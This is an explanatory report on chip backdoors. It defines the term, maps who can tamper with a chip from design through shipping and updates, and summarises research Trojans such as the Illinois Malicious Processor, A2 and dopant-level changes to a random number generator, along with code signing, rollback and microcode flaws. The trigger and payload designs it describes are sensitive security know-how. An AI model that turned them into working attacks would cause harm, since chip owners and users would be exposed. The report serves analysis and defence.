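# Hardware and software backdoors in computing chips: definitions, costs and detection

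## What counts as a backdoor in a chip, and where can one be put in?

A backdoor is a deliberate, concealed way to get around a computer system's normal protections or to take control of it. A common example is a secret password that a programmer has left in a login routine. Backdoors in chips are potentially more powerful, because all the software in a machine, including its security software, runs on the chips and relies on them. Someone who alters a chip, or the code closest to it, may be able to read data that the owner thinks is safe, or use a kill switch, which lets someone other than the owner disable the chip. Such a backdoor usually has a trigger, which is the condition that activates it, such as a date or a rare pattern of input, and a payload, which is what it does once activated.

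In Yuyuantiantan's *How the United States Installs 'Backdoors' in Chips* (2025), an unnamed security expert said that hardware backdoors are expensive to add during production and that software is more flexible. A Chinese state-linked account published the article during a dispute over Nvidia's H20 chip. Readers can't assess the expert's claim without knowing what counts as "hardware", and people who write about chips disagree about that.

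### The layers of a chip

The lowest layer consists of transistors, microscopic switches that a factory forms in silicon. A large modern chip has billions of them, and designers seldom draw them singly. They assemble the chip from standard cells, ready-made small circuits such as the inverter, which turns a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1. Wires join the cells into logic that can add two numbers, or decide whether a program may read a given piece of memory. Once the factory has finished, transistors and logic stay as they are. (Field-programmable gate arrays, whose buyers configure the logic themselves, are the main exception.)

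The next layer above a chip's logic is code, and nobody can rewrite the first code that runs. Apple's *Boot process for iPad and iPhone devices* describes a typical arrangement. When the device gets power, its main processor runs instructions from the Boot ROM, a read-only memory whose contents Apple fixes during fabrication. Those contents include a public key, which the processor uses to check Apple's cryptographic signature on the next program, the bootloader. The bootloader then checks the core of the operating system. Such checks are called code signing, and under them the chip runs only code that the holder of a secret key has approved. Trust in every later stage depends on the permanent code, which nothing checks.

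Many processors also contain microcode, low-level code that defines how some of their instructions run. An instruction that looks like a single step to a programmer may be several smaller steps in microcode. The manufacturer puts one version into read-only memory on the chip so that the processor can start, but updates are a normal part of running such a chip. *Microcode updates*, from the open-source firmware project coreboot, warns that the built-in version often contains bugs and that newer machines hardly start without an update. Intel regards a processor without the correct microcode as operating out of specification.

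*An Exploratory Analysis of Microcode as a Building Block for System Defenses* (2020) describes how microcode updates work on modern x86 processors, the family found in most PCs and servers. The machine's firmware or operating system passes the update to the processor, which copies it into a small internal memory and keeps a list of read-only microcode addresses to intercept. Whenever the processor reaches one of those addresses, it jumps to the new code. An update can therefore change what an instruction does while leaving the original microcode in place. *Reverse Engineering x86 Processor Microcode* (2019) adds that the small memory loses its contents when the power goes off, so the machine has to reload the update at every start.

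Firmware is the code in or beside a chip that starts it up and manages it. It is usually stored in flash memory, which keeps its contents without power and which the vendor can overwrite. The driver and the programming toolkit are further from the hardware. The operating system uses the driver to hand work to the chip, and developers use the toolkit, such as Nvidia's CUDA, to write software for the chip. Vendors replace drivers and toolkits routinely. They change firmware less often, and *A Survey of Chip-Based Hardware Backdoors* (Sahu, 2024) points out that some firmware never changes in a device's lifetime.

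### Who has access, and when

Many people work on a chip before it reaches its owner. A company designing a large chip buys some ready-made blocks, such as memory controllers or whole processor cores, from outside vendors and fits them into its own design. The vendor's engineers can put a backdoor into a block, and the buyer may not be able to see everything in it. *Automatic Hardware Trojan Insertion using Machine Learning* (2022) lists the forms a malicious change can take, from a readable description of what a circuit does, through a netlist (a list of gates and their connections), to the finished silicon.

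The company's own designers have the most access. Sahu considers it relatively straightforward for a skilled infiltrator with the design files to insert a backdoor, though the change still has to get past colleagues and testing. A backdoor can also come from the design tools, the programs that translate a description of the chip into gates, place the gates and route the wires between them. *TPAD* (2015) lists a malicious tool that alters the logic or the layout without the designer's knowledge as one of the ways to insert a backdoor. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA control about 70 per cent of the market for design tools, by Sahu's figures. One malicious tool could therefore affect many customers' chips, but an attacker would first have to compromise a closely guarded product.

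*Information Flow Tracking Methods for Protecting Cyber-Physical Systems against Hardware Trojans* (2023) offers a rule of thumb that the earlier an attacker inserts a Trojan, the broader its impact and the lower the attack's cost. The broader impact is plausible because chips share design blocks and tools. The claim about cost needs figures to support it, and the cost depends heavily on whether the attacker already has access.

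Design ends with the layout, a geometric drawing of every layer of the chip, usually stored as a GDSII file. Mask makers turn the drawing into a mask set, the patterned plates used to print those layers onto silicon. A foundry, which manufactures chips from other companies' designs, then prints the layers. *SALSy* (2023) observes that the design team has no control over the chip from that point on.

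Foundry staff handle the chip itself but know less about it than its designers, because they see its shapes without knowing what each part is for. *T-TER* (2019) divides an attack at the foundry into three tasks: finding empty space for extra components, attaching them to a wire that matters for security, and wiring the components to one another. *An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries* (2019) also considers a foundry that replaces little-used logic to make room, or simply removes something. Sahu reports a general view that attacks at the mask and wafer stage are less feasible because they require access to many separate processes, but also calls fabrication attractive to attackers because changes made there are so hard to detect. Both can be true, because an outsider would have to get into all those processes, while the foundry's management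 already runs them.

After fabrication, other companies cut the wafer into chips, package them, test them and mount them on boards, often in other countries. Their staff could swap a genuine chip for an altered one or falsify a test result. These companies may also load the first firmware and the security keys, so a backdoor can be added during production without altering any transistors. People who make the cost claim tend to conflate production-stage backdoors with hardware backdoors.

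Distributors, carriers and anyone able to intercept a parcel have access to hardware during shipping. *Interdiction in Practice* (2019) recounts the allegation, which arose from Edward Snowden's disclosures, that the US National Security Agency intercepted communications equipment on its way to customers to install backdoors. The journalist Glenn Greenwald claimed that Cisco routers had received modified firmware in this way. If so, the agency needed only temporary possession of the equipment, not the cooperation of a designer or a foundry.

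The vendor can still add a backdoor after the sale through an update, and so can anyone who gains control of the vendor's signing key or build systems. Ma and Wu (2025), in *警惕!芯片安装“后门”,招数不少* ("Beware! There are plenty of tricks for installing 'backdoors' in chips"), quote Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security company 360, as saying that drivers for graphics processors would make a good hiding place because they are complicated, frequently updated, and hard to examine thoroughly in every version.

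### Where hardware ends and software begins

Yuyuantiantan defined hardware and software backdoors as most people would. Hardware backdoors were physical, mainly logic circuits left in a chip during design or manufacture, and software backdoors were instructions inside programs. The article gave two examples of a hardware kill switch for the H20. One was a circuit in the power management module that would cut the power after, say, 500 hours of use. The other was a change to the boot firmware that would make the chip check its location or authorisation before starting. But boot firmware is a program, so by Yuyuantiantan's own definition the second example is a software backdoor, unless the firmware is stored in permanent memory, which the article did not specify.

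Ma and Wu avoid the inconsistency by defining a hardware backdoor more widely, as malicious circuitry *or code* deliberately planted in a hardware device. General reference works often class firmware as hardware too. Some of them also distinguish a "backdoor", which comes from the original designer, from a "Trojan", which an outsider inserts later. Sahu treats the two words as synonyms. Sahu also calls firmware an intrinsic part of the hardware, but mostly sets it aside because it reaches devices through a different supply chain.

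Researchers who study malicious circuits tend to use a narrower term, "hardware Trojan". *CITADEL* (2026) defines hardware Trojans as malicious modifications to integrated circuits, which an attacker can insert at any point from the early description of the design to fabrication. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Controlled Circuit Aging* (2020) specifies that the designer does not know of the change. By that definition, a kill switch that a chip company built into its own product would not be a Trojan, however hostile its purpose. *A survey of Digital Manufacturing Hardware and Software Trojans* (2023) also describes "cross-domain" cases, in which a malicious hardware component changes a device's software.

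Whether anyone can still change a backdoor matters more for its cost, detection and removal than what it is called. In this report, a hardware backdoor is one that would remain after someone replaced all the rewritable code in and around the chip with clean copies. A software backdoor is one that this replacement would remove. "Hardware Trojan" keeps its research meaning of a malicious change to circuitry.

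| Where the backdoor sits | After the replacement | Class |
|---|---|---|
| An added logic gate | The gate and its wiring remain | Hardware |
| Permanent boot code | The code remains, because the factory fixed it in the chip | Hardware |
| A microcode update | The update goes, and a clean one takes its place | Software |
| A driver | The backdoor goes with the old file | Software |

Permanent boot code is hard to classify because it is written by programmers, like software, but no one can overwrite it. Chip designers can provide a way to patch around it. MITRE's *Missing Ability to Patch ROM Code*, an entry in a public catalogue of security weaknesses, recommends patches that load at the next start or that the vendor programs into fuses, which are tiny one-time switches on the chip. Fuse patches are limited in size and number. Some of the code that prepares the hardware and verifies a patch's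 signature can never be patched, so a backdoor there could not be removed or bypassed. A patch might bypass a backdoor elsewhere in the same memory, but the malicious code would remain in the silicon, so it counts as a hardware backdoor with a remedy. The same applies to a backdoor in the chip's original microcode, which an update can intercept but not erase.

The test is whether a clean replacement is possible, but the owner may be unable to carry one out, since code signing can reserve that power for the vendor. Software backdoors can also be hard to remove. A firmware backdoor can survive a reinstalled operating system and a wiped disk, as Sahu notes, although installing clean firmware removes it. If a design combines hardware and software, each part has to be classified separately. For example, if a driver update sends the signal that activates a hidden circuit, replacing the driver removes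 the source of the signal but leaves the hardware backdoor intact and inactive.

The claim that hardware backdoors are more costly and less flexible than software ones depends partly on how firmware is classified. A chip might, for example, refuse to start unless it finds a valid authorisation. If that check is built into the circuitry, it has to be in the layout before the foundry makes the chip, and changing it later means making new silicon. If the check is in rewritable boot firmware, the vendor can write it in a few lines, sign it and send it out years after the sale, then withdraw it the next month. Counting firmware as hardware makes the claim look weak, because it puts one of the cheaper and more flexible methods in the category that is supposed to be costly and rigid. Counting it as software makes the claim look much stronger, but also gives software some of the stealth and persistence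 usually credited to hardware. A comparison of hardware and software backdoors therefore means very little unless it says which category includes firmware.

### Flaws, debugging features and declared controls

A backdoor, as this report uses the term, must be both hidden and intentional, so many things that let an intruder into a chip are not backdoors. Official definitions give little help in telling the difference. The glossary entry for *backdoor* from NIST, the US standards institute, begins with an undocumented way of gaining access to a computer system and doesn't mention purpose, so a forgotten test port would qualify. The National Security Archive's *Cyber Glossary* records an older US government wording, a hidden mechanism for circumventing security controls, which stresses concealment. It also records the Cyberspace Solarium Commission's 2020 phrase, "an intentionally designed vulnerability",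 which stresses intent.

A backdoor must be intentional, so accidental flaws do not count, however serious. Spectre and Meltdown, two weaknesses found in processors from several manufacturers, let programs read memory they should not have been able to access. They arose from techniques for making processors faster, and nobody has shown that a designer intended the weaknesses.

Zdziarski (2016), in *Backdoor*, proposes a fuller test. To count as a backdoor, a mechanism must subvert the purposes that its maker disclosed to the owner, be active without the owner's consent, and be controlled by an undisclosed party. A router that accepts a secret maintenance password meets all three conditions. An update service that does what the vendor said it would do is not a backdoor. If a criminal hijacks that service, Zdziarski calls it a compromised mechanism rather than a backdoor, because the owner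 had agreed to run it.

A circuit that makes a chip fail after 500 hours, with no outside signal, seems better counted as a backdoor, because whoever chose the 500 hours controlled the chip in advance. It is a hard case for the question about control, since Zdziarski excludes destructive code that its creator cannot steer once it is loose, and the circuit looks much like that.

Concealment separates backdoors from declared controls. NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a statement from August 2025, makes a distinction that is not quite the same, based on who holds the controls. It contrasts optional software that the user controls, such as a phone's remote-wipe feature, with a kill switch hardwired into a chip. The Clipper chip, which the US government introduced in 1993, encrypted communications but gave the authorities access through a store of keys. NVIDIA calls this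 a backdoor, as most people do, but it was strictly a declared control because the government had announced it. Announcing it did not make it safer, and researchers found flaws that could have let others tamper with the system.

A chip maker can also declare that a control exists without disclosing everything it can do. Intel's Management Engine is a small separate computer built into nearly all the company's chipsets since 2008, with access to memory and the network. Intel presents it as a tool for remote administration and denies that it is a backdoor. Sahu counts it as one, citing its privileges and its proprietary code, which outsiders cannot audit. Under the definition used here, the engine is a declared control, but a hidden function inside it would be a backdoor, which outsiders would struggle to detect without reading the code.

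Even full access to the code might not show whether something is a backdoor, because intent is not visible in a circuit or a program. In *Backdoors*, Thomas and Francillon model a system as a set of states and the transitions between them. They compare what the developer meant to build, what actually exists, what the user expects, and what an analyst reconstructs by taking the system apart. The developer intends a backdoor, and it exists in the actual system, but the user does not expect it. The analyst can examine the actual system but has no direct access to the developer's intentions.

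If the code compares a username with a fixed secret word and then opens an administrator's session, the path from trigger to payload is explicit, and Thomas and Francillon classify the backdoor as intentional. If the path runs through a programming error, such as a routine that accepts more text than it has room for, the technical evidence is the same whether someone planted the error or made it by accident. Thomas and Francillon call such a construct a "deniable backdoor" if other evidence points to intent, and an accidental vulnerability if none does. In 2003, for example, records of who changed which line exposed an attempt to plant a backdoor in the Linux kernel. For products without public source code, an analyst can compare successive versions but must then judge whether a change had any legitimate reason.

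Thomas and Francillon found an explicit path in all eleven real-world backdoors that they modelled, and concluded that the makers should be held accountable for them. This may not hold for other backdoors, because these eleven had already been found and recognised, and crude backdoors are easier to recognise. Their work also concentrates on software. In a chip, an added circuit that waits for one rare pattern would be hard to explain as a mistake, but *SALSy* also describes Trojans that change a circuit's performance without changing its logic, and attackers who manipulate the manufacturing process to introduce defects. A chip altered in either of these ways could be mistaken for a badly made one.

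Leftover debugging features are even harder to classify. Engineers deliberately build secret passwords and test modes into products to repair and check them, and manufacturers often give that explanation when an outsider finds one. The code shows that someone meant to create the entrance, but only documents or witnesses can show whether they meant to leave it open after the sale, and for whom.

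## How does a backdoor made of circuitry work?

A processor keeps track of whether the program it is running may do anything or only what the operating system allows. In a simple processor, this is recorded in a single bit, stored in a flip-flop, a small circuit that holds a 0 or a 1. An attacker can add an OR gate, which outputs 1 if either of its inputs is 1, just before the flip-flop. One input carries the value that the original design would have stored, and the other comes from a hidden circuit that nearly always outputs 0. While the hidden circuit outputs 0, the gate passes the original value along and the processor works as its designers intended. When it outputs 1, the bit becomes 1 regardless of the original value, and the running program has complete control of the machine.

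The hidden circuit is the trigger and the OR gate is the payload. An attacker wants a trigger that they can set off at will but that testing and ordinary use never set off. *T-TER* adds that the ideal trigger is also small. These aims conflict because, according to *A2* (Yang, Hicks and colleagues, 2016), a more complex trigger is better hidden while the chip runs but affects the circuits around it more, which makes it easier to find by inspection or measurement.

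### Triggers

The simplest trigger compares the data passing through the chip with a fixed pattern. The longer the pattern, the less often it will appear by chance. If a billion random 32-bit values passed through every second, a given value would appear about every four seconds on average. A given 64-bit value would take nearly 600 years at the same rate. Real data aren't random, so these figures are only a guide, but they show why a few dozen extra bits can keep ordinary testing from setting off the trigger.

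*TroPUF* (2026) tests three variations on this idea. The first trigger scrambles the input by combining parts of it, then compares the result with a hidden constant. The second responds only to three particular inputs in the right order, and starts over if a wrong one arrives. The third counts each use of the circuit and fires at a set total. Yuyuantiantan's imagined 500-hour kill switch would also be a counter. A counter needs no message from the attacker, but that also means the attacker can't choose when it fires or spare a particular machine. The total must also be high enough that the counter doesn't fire during the factory's tests.

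Other triggers respond to physical conditions. *Trojan Awakener* (Krachenfels, Seifert and Tajik, 2021) mentions temperature, supply voltage and operating frequency. *Side Channel Hardware Trojan for Provably Secure SCA Protected Implementations* (2020) describes a working example in an encryption circuit protected by masking, which mixes secret values with random ones so that the chip's power use does not reveal them. Without adding or removing any logic, the researchers altered the circuit so that the masking failed at one particular clock frequency. When they ran their prototype chips at that frequency, power measurements were enough to recover the key.

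Sensors respond to the outside world, so an attacker can send the trigger through the sensor itself. In *SenTrojan*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested analogue Trojans in 14 sensors, with sound, ultrasound, lasers and radio interference as possible carriers for the trigger. One of their two designs checks the incoming signal's frequency, strength and duration before it acts. That design never went off by mistake in their tests, and across both designs the trigger worked more than 95 per cent of the time on average. Once the Trojan is active, the sensor might give no valid reading, a constant false one, or a changing false one that the attacker controls. The attacker needs no access to the victim's software, which is unusual among the designs described here.

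### Payloads

Most published payloads do one of four things. The first is to leak a secret. In an early design from IBM, a 16-bit counter switched off parts of an encryption circuit at a chosen moment, so that the circuit's output revealed the key. The malicious circuit existed only in simulation and took up the area of 406 gates. A Trojan can also leak a secret through a side channel, which bypasses the chip's normal outputs. *Hardware Trojan Insertion in Finalized Layouts* (2021) describes a manufactured test chip with four encryption cores, whose Trojans leak keys this way. The attacker has to get close enough to take measurements, which is realistic for a payment card but much less so for a server in a guarded building.

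Raising a program's privileges, as with the OR gate, is more versatile, because the program can then do whatever the attacker wants. Weakening encryption is harder to notice. The chip still encrypts and decrypts correctly, so the owner has no reason to suspect that someone else can guess the keys. A payload that stops the chip can be equally simple, such as a gate that blocks the clock signal the other circuits depend on. Some researchers have proposed making transistors wear out early instead, but then the attacker can't predict when a given chip will fail.

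### The Illinois Malicious Processor

*Designing and implementing malicious hardware* (King, Tucek and colleagues, 2008) criticised the IBM design because it could steal only one kind of key. An attacker who wanted passwords would need another circuit, and it was hard to see how anyone could build something as elaborate as a database query from a few hundred gates. The paper instead proposed adding a small, general mechanism to the processor and leaving the details of the attack to software.

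King and colleagues made two malicious versions of the Leon3, an open-source processor. In one, a small circuit in the processor's cache, its fast internal memory, detects a prearranged sequence of bytes. Any program can produce the sequence, however few rights it has. Once the sequence appears, the processor stops enforcing the rule that keeps ordinary programs out of the operating system's memory. King and colleagues wrote a program that used this access to find its own record in that memory and change the listed owner to "root", the account with unlimited rights. The program needed no password and created no log entry. The mechanism added 959 logic gates to the 1,787,958 in their configuration of the Leon3, an increase of 0.05 per cent.

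The other version added 1,341 gates, an increase of about 0.08 per cent, and gave the processor a hidden "shadow mode". In this mode, the processor runs instructions from a reserved part of the cache, so they are invisible to the operating system and leave almost no trace outside the processor. The attacker first sends the machine an unsolicited network packet. The operating system will discard the packet, but it must first read the contents to verify a checksum. As the bytes pass through the processor, the hidden circuit detects the trigger and loads the rest of the packet as secret firmware. The firmware interferes with the password check so that anyone who types "letmein" can log in to any account, and it removes itself after a successful login.

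King and colleagues ran this attack on a real computer with a full version of Linux, and found that it slowed other programs by 1.34 per cent on average. When an intruder logged in with the proper password and stole the same file, the slowdown was 1.32 per cent, so almost all of it came from the theft rather than the backdoor. Leaving shadow mode on the whole time caused a far more noticeable slowdown of 13 per cent. A third attack, which collected users' passwords, needed shadow mode on continuously, and King and colleagues tested it only in a simulator.

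The computer's processor, however, ran at 40 MHz on a field-programmable gate array rather than being manufactured as a chip, so its owner could have removed the backdoor by loading a clean configuration. The experiment shows that the logic works in a complete system and that a designer could add it with little effort, since the shadow-mode version needed 117 more lines in a description of about 11,200. It doesn't show that anyone could get the same change past a company's reviewers or into a finished layout.

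A backdoor made of circuitry can also be flexible if it runs firmware sent by the attacker, which complicates the claim that software backdoors are the flexible kind. In a manufactured version, the 1,341 gates would be permanent, so the attacker would have to settle the mechanism and its trigger beforehand. But the attacker could send different firmware later, after the victim had changed operating systems, or use the same gates for an entirely different purpose.

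### A2

A digital counter needs a flip-flop for every binary digit and more logic to do the adding, which is a lot to hide in a finished layout. Yang and colleagues replaced the counter with a capacitor, which stores electric charge. They connected the capacitor to a processor wire that rarely switches between 0 and 1 in normal use, but that an attacker's program can switch rapidly.

The circuit has in fact two capacitors, one much smaller than the other. When the wire is at 0, the small one charges up to the supply voltage. When the wire goes to 1, the circuit connects the two, and charge flows across until their voltages are equal. If the large capacitor was at voltage V beforehand, it rises by

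ΔV = (V_supply − V) × C_small / (C_small + C_large)

where the Cs are the sizes of the capacitors. Each step closes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap. If the large capacitor were nine times the size of the small one, for example, the fraction would be a tenth, and the voltage would pass half the supply after seven steps. Charge also leaks away all the time. Occasional switching therefore comes to nothing, whereas a quick burst fills the capacitor faster than it drains. Once the voltage crosses a threshold, the payload acts. This is one extra gate on the line that normally puts the privilege bit into its starting state when the processor resets, and it makes the running program a privileged one.

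Yang and colleagues chose a wire that switches when a program divides by zero. Ordinary programs rarely do this, but an attacker can write one that does it repeatedly. The processor, an open-source design called the OR1200, records the error and continues, so the operating system has no reason to intervene. Another version of the trigger, less likely to fire by accident, has two stages and fires only if a program keeps alternating between two kinds of division.

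Unlike the Illinois team, Yang and colleagues had their processor manufactured, in a 65-nanometre process. They had little choice, because software that simulates digital logic ignores partial charges, and software that simulates voltages is too slow for a whole processor. Both triggers worked on all ten chips they tested, at six temperatures from −25 to 100 °C. Depending on the version of the circuit and how fast the wire switched, the capacitor needed about 7 to 14 switches on average. (Communications of the ACM's *Are Computer Chips the New Security Threat?* put the number in the thousands or tens of thousands, which the measurements contradict.) The more compact version was less dependable when the wire switched slowly, and at about 11 MHz it failed on two of the ten chips.

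Five ordinary benchmark programs, run at the same six temperatures, never set off either trigger. These were only five of the 31 programs in the suite, so the result is good evidence that accidental triggering would be rare, but not that it would never happen. If it did happen, it might go unnoticed, since most legitimate programs run the same way with or without extra privileges.

The paper is famous for an attack that takes "as little as one gate", but this count understates the attack's size. One custom cell holds the capacitors, their switches and the threshold detector. The smaller version of that cell is as wide as eight of the smallest ordinary gates, and the payload needs a gate of its own. *T-TER* counts two added cells. The attack is still small, since a digital counter that did the same job took 91 cells, and all of A2 occupied less than 0.08 per cent of the chip.

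The test was easier than a real attack. Yang and colleagues had laid out the chip themselves and knew which wire was which, while a foundry would have to work this out from the shapes in the layout. They also used a simple processor, the OR1200. They expect a modern PC processor to have many more suitable wires, but it also has several copies of its arithmetic units, so a trigger connected to only one might work only some of the time.

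### The dopant-level Trojan

A foundry makes transistors by adding small amounts of impurities, called dopants, to silicon. One type of dopant adds mobile electrons and the other creates a shortage of them, and a transistor works only if each type is in the right place. In *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (2013), Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues proposed a Trojan made entirely of misplaced dopants.

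An inverter is the simplest example. One of its two transistors connects the output to the power supply, which gives a 1, and the other connects it to ground, which gives a 0. If the foundry puts the opposite dopant into the first transistor, the output is permanently connected to the supply. A similar change to the second transistor cuts the output off from ground. The inverter now outputs 1 whatever its input. The wiring and the outlines of the transistors are unchanged, so the usual photographs of a chip's layers look normal.

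A gate stuck at 1 usually breaks something, and the factory's tests catch it. Becker and colleagues needed a circuit that stuck bits could compromise while it still appeared to work correctly, so they chose a random number generator. Computers use random numbers to make encryption keys, and anyone who can guess the numbers can guess the keys. The researchers based their target on Intel's published description of the generator in its Ivy Bridge processors. In the generator's last stage, the standard cipher AES encrypts an unpredictable 128-bit value under an unpredictable 128-bit key to produce the random number (extended version, Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2014).

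The Trojan fixes every bit of the key, and all but n bits of the value, at constants chosen by the attacker. The output can then take only 2ⁿ values. With n = 32, that is about 4.3 billion possibilities, which an ordinary computer can try quickly. An unmodified generator has 2¹²⁸, a 39-digit number. AES scrambles its input so thoroughly that the output still looks random to anyone who doesn't know the constants. With n = 32, it passed every test in NIST's randomness suite.

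The generator also tests itself every time it starts. It feeds in a known input, reduces four of its outputs to a 32-bit checksum, and compares this with a stored value. A stuck bit should change the checksum. However, the attacker also knows the input and can search for constants that give the correct checksum. Becker and colleagues estimated that this search would take about two billion tries in simulation. The self-test would still catch real manufacturing faults. Intel had also left out the usual test connections because it feared intruders would use them, so the attacker had no other functional test to pass.

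The Trojan changes four of the 32 transistors in each flip-flop it alters. When n is 32, it has to alter 224 flip-flops, so it changes nearly 900 transistors. By that measure it is a bigger change than A2, but it adds no components or wires. It has the weakest experimental support of the three, because Becker and colleagues relied on simulation and never manufactured the chip. They argue that the method is practical because some companies already use very similar dopant changes to protect their circuits from copying. They present no evidence that Intel's own chips contain such a Trojan.

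The dopant Trojan has no trigger. Yang and colleagues regard this as a weakness, because a payload that is always active gives testers more chances to notice it, and *T-TER* objects that the attacker has little control. Both objections apply less to the random number generator. It is always weak, but only someone who knows the constants can easily exploit this, so the constants largely serve as a secret trigger. The attacker still can't switch the weakness off or limit it to one user.

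Becker and colleagues also used dopant changes to leak a key. They altered two gates in an encryption circuit designed to keep its power use from depending on the data. The circuit still calculated the right answers, but for one combination of inputs, the energy used by the altered part rose from about 68 to 121 femtojoules. For the other combinations, it barely changed. In simulation, this difference was enough to identify the key, and the circuit resisted common power-measurement attacks about as well as before.

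### What the circuit needs from software

In all three designs, a small change in the right place has a large effect because much of a computer's security depends on a small amount of hardware. A single bit determines whether a program is privileged, and every key that a machine generates may depend on the same 256 bits in its random number generator.

The attacker usually also needs software. The program that exploits the Illinois processor's memory mechanism must first get onto the machine, and King and colleagues admit that it is visible there, at least until it takes steps to hide. A2 needs a program that divides by zero thousands of times faster than any legitimate program would. Yang and colleagues thought that code in a web page, or the signals reaching a radar, might trigger it, but they tested neither. Shadow mode needs only a single packet, but the operating system still has to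 read it. On an isolated machine that ran only its owner's programs, any of these backdoors could go unused for years.

Even an attacker who has an account on the machine and can run programs on it may find the backdoor unreliable, because operating systems constantly interrupt one program to run another, at moments the attacker can't predict. Moschos, Monrose and Keromytis (2024), in *Towards Practical Fabrication Stage Attacks Using Interrupt-Resilient Hardware Trojans*, found that an interruption can separate the trigger from the event that the payload was meant to alter, such as a particular access to memory. They then designed Trojans that tolerate such interruptions.

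Sometimes the attacker has to tamper with the software supply chain as well. A group at the Technical University of Munich began designing processors for security research in 2019. In *RISC-V Triplet*, Schupp, Karl and colleagues report that one of the resulting chips included Trojans to demonstrate the risk. *CRESS* (2026) analyses a chip into which two members of the group, Hepp and Sigl, had put four Trojans. One of these can send out any data the attacker wants through the chip's power use or radio emissions, but it also requires changes to the compiler, the program that translates programmers' code into instructions for the chip. An attacker would therefore have to compromise both the chip and the compiler, which would give an investigator two places to look.

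The exceptions are backdoors that need no message or receive it by another route. A backdoor triggered by a counter runs by itself, and a Trojan in a sensor responds to a sound or a beam of light. The weakened random number generator needs only the victim's own software, which routinely requests keys from it. The attacker can do the rest of the work elsewhere, on intercepted messages.

More recent designs hide the circuitry in new places. *An Automated Framework for Generating Stealthy Cell-Embedded Hardware Trojans* (2026) puts the malicious behaviour inside the standard cells, so a designer who buys a compromised cell library unknowingly builds the Trojan into the chip. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) gave a processor a privilege backdoor by swapping cells for others that look the same under a microscope, though they took the design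 only as far as the layout.

Dorschel and colleagues stress that nobody can patch or remove a Trojan once the chip has been made. An owner who learns of one can replace the chip or try to keep the trigger from reaching it, for instance by using a firewall to drop packets containing the known pattern. But the attacker also can't correct a mistake in the circuit, change the trigger after it becomes known, or remove the backdoor when investigators start looking. If the constants in the random number generator leaked, whoever obtained them could guess keys from every affected chip, including any that the attacker's own side had bought.

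## How does a backdoor delivered through software work?

Code is easier to correct than a circuit. A vendor fixes a mistake in its firmware by sending customers a new version, and an attacker who controls those updates can revise a backdoor the same way. Gaining that control is hard because code must be built, signed, distributed and checked at start-up before it runs on the chip, and the attacker has to get past every stage after the point of entry.

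### From source code to running chip

The earliest place to hide a backdoor is the source code, the text that programmers write. The examples in *ROSA* (2025) include a fixed username and password in a web server's login module and a non-standard command that gives full control of a file server. The attacker must be a developer or take over a developer's account. Vendors also use code from outside projects, so an attacker can join one of those instead, as someone did with the compression library XZ Utils.

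A build system translates the source code into the machine code that the vendor ships. An attacker who controls the build system can add a backdoor during the translation, as intruders did at the software company SolarWinds. The source code stays clean, so reviewers find nothing wrong with it.

Next, the vendor signs the result. Its signing system reduces the file to a hash, a short fingerprint that should change if the file changes, and signs the hash with a secret key. The chip checks the signature with the matching public key. If the scheme is sound, a valid signature shows that the holder of the secret key approved the file and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the code is benign. A backdoor inserted before signing gets a genuine signature. Code signing then protects the backdoor, because an owner who removes it invalidates the signature and the chip refuses to run the cleaned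 file.

An attacker who acts after software has been signed needs the secret key, a flaw in the signature check, or a validly signed file that already has a useful flaw. *Equation Group* (2015), a report by the security company Kaspersky, describes an espionage group that used such a file. The group exploited a flaw in a signed driver from CloneCD, a disc-copying program, to get its own code into the core of Windows. The flaw had been known since 2009, but nobody had revoked the driver's signature by the time Kaspersky wrote the report.

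The signed file reaches customers through the vendor's website, computer makers and distributors of operating systems. Someone who controls only these channels can't alter the file without invalidating the signature, but can withhold it or send an older version, which also has a genuine signature. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes the usual defence, rollback protection, in which the chip keeps a version number in secure memory and rejects firmware whose number isn't higher. AMD's Milan server processors lack this protection for the bootloader stored outside the chip, which runs early in startup. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, a 2026 analysis of those processors, found that an attacker can reinstall a signed version with a known flaw and use the flaw to run their own code. AMD can't add the missing check because the code that would perform it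 can't be changed.

The last check comes when the chip starts. In Nvidia's H100, a graphics processor (GPU) for data centres, a small security processor starts first and runs from permanent memory. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, the driver on the main computer gives this processor the location and signature of the next piece of firmware. The security processor verifies and starts that piece, which then verifies and starts the firmware that manages the GPU. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, note that Nvidia signs both pieces and typically ships them with its driver releases. A customer who installs a new driver may therefore also install new firmware. An attacker who had compromised only the driver couldn't get the GPU to run altered firmware, because the GPU would reject it.

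Someone with physical access to a machine can also try to make a bad signature pass by briefly disturbing the supply voltage during the check. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* explains that this can work if the chip has no protection against it. The method helps a thief or a dishonest owner more than a spy working remotely.

The H100 can also produce an attestation report, a signed list of hashes of the firmware and settings in use. The customer's software compares these with reference hashes that it downloads from Nvidia. A match is good evidence that nobody has replaced Nvidia's firmware. But if Nvidia had published firmware with a backdoor, the reference hashes would be those of the backdoored firmware, and the comparison would succeed.

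Once the code runs, the damage it can do depends on its privileges. Nvidia's GPUs contain several small control processors, and the most trusted firmware on them can access nearly everything on the chip, according to *Falcon (FAst Logic Controller)* in the Linux kernel documentation. A backdoor in that firmware would be far more useful to an attacker than one in an ordinary program.

### Microcode and the EntrySign flaw

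Microcode is the code closest to the circuitry that a vendor can still update. *Reverse Engineering x86 Processor Microcode* tested malicious updates on AMD processor families from 2003 to 2013, which accepted updates without a cryptographic signature. The researchers altered the division instruction so that it worked normally unless a program divided one chosen number by another. That division made the processor run instructions hidden in the constants of a harmless-looking program, and a web page open in Firefox could trigger it. Unusual divisions also trigger the A2 circuit, but its designers had to put it in the chip's layout, whereas the researchers wrote the microcode Trojan for unmodified chips that had left the factory years earlier.

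AMD began protecting its microcode updates with strong cryptography in 2011. In 2024, Google researchers found a flaw, now known as EntrySign, that let them bypass this protection on newer processors. Solar Designer (2025) quotes their explanation at length in *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability*.

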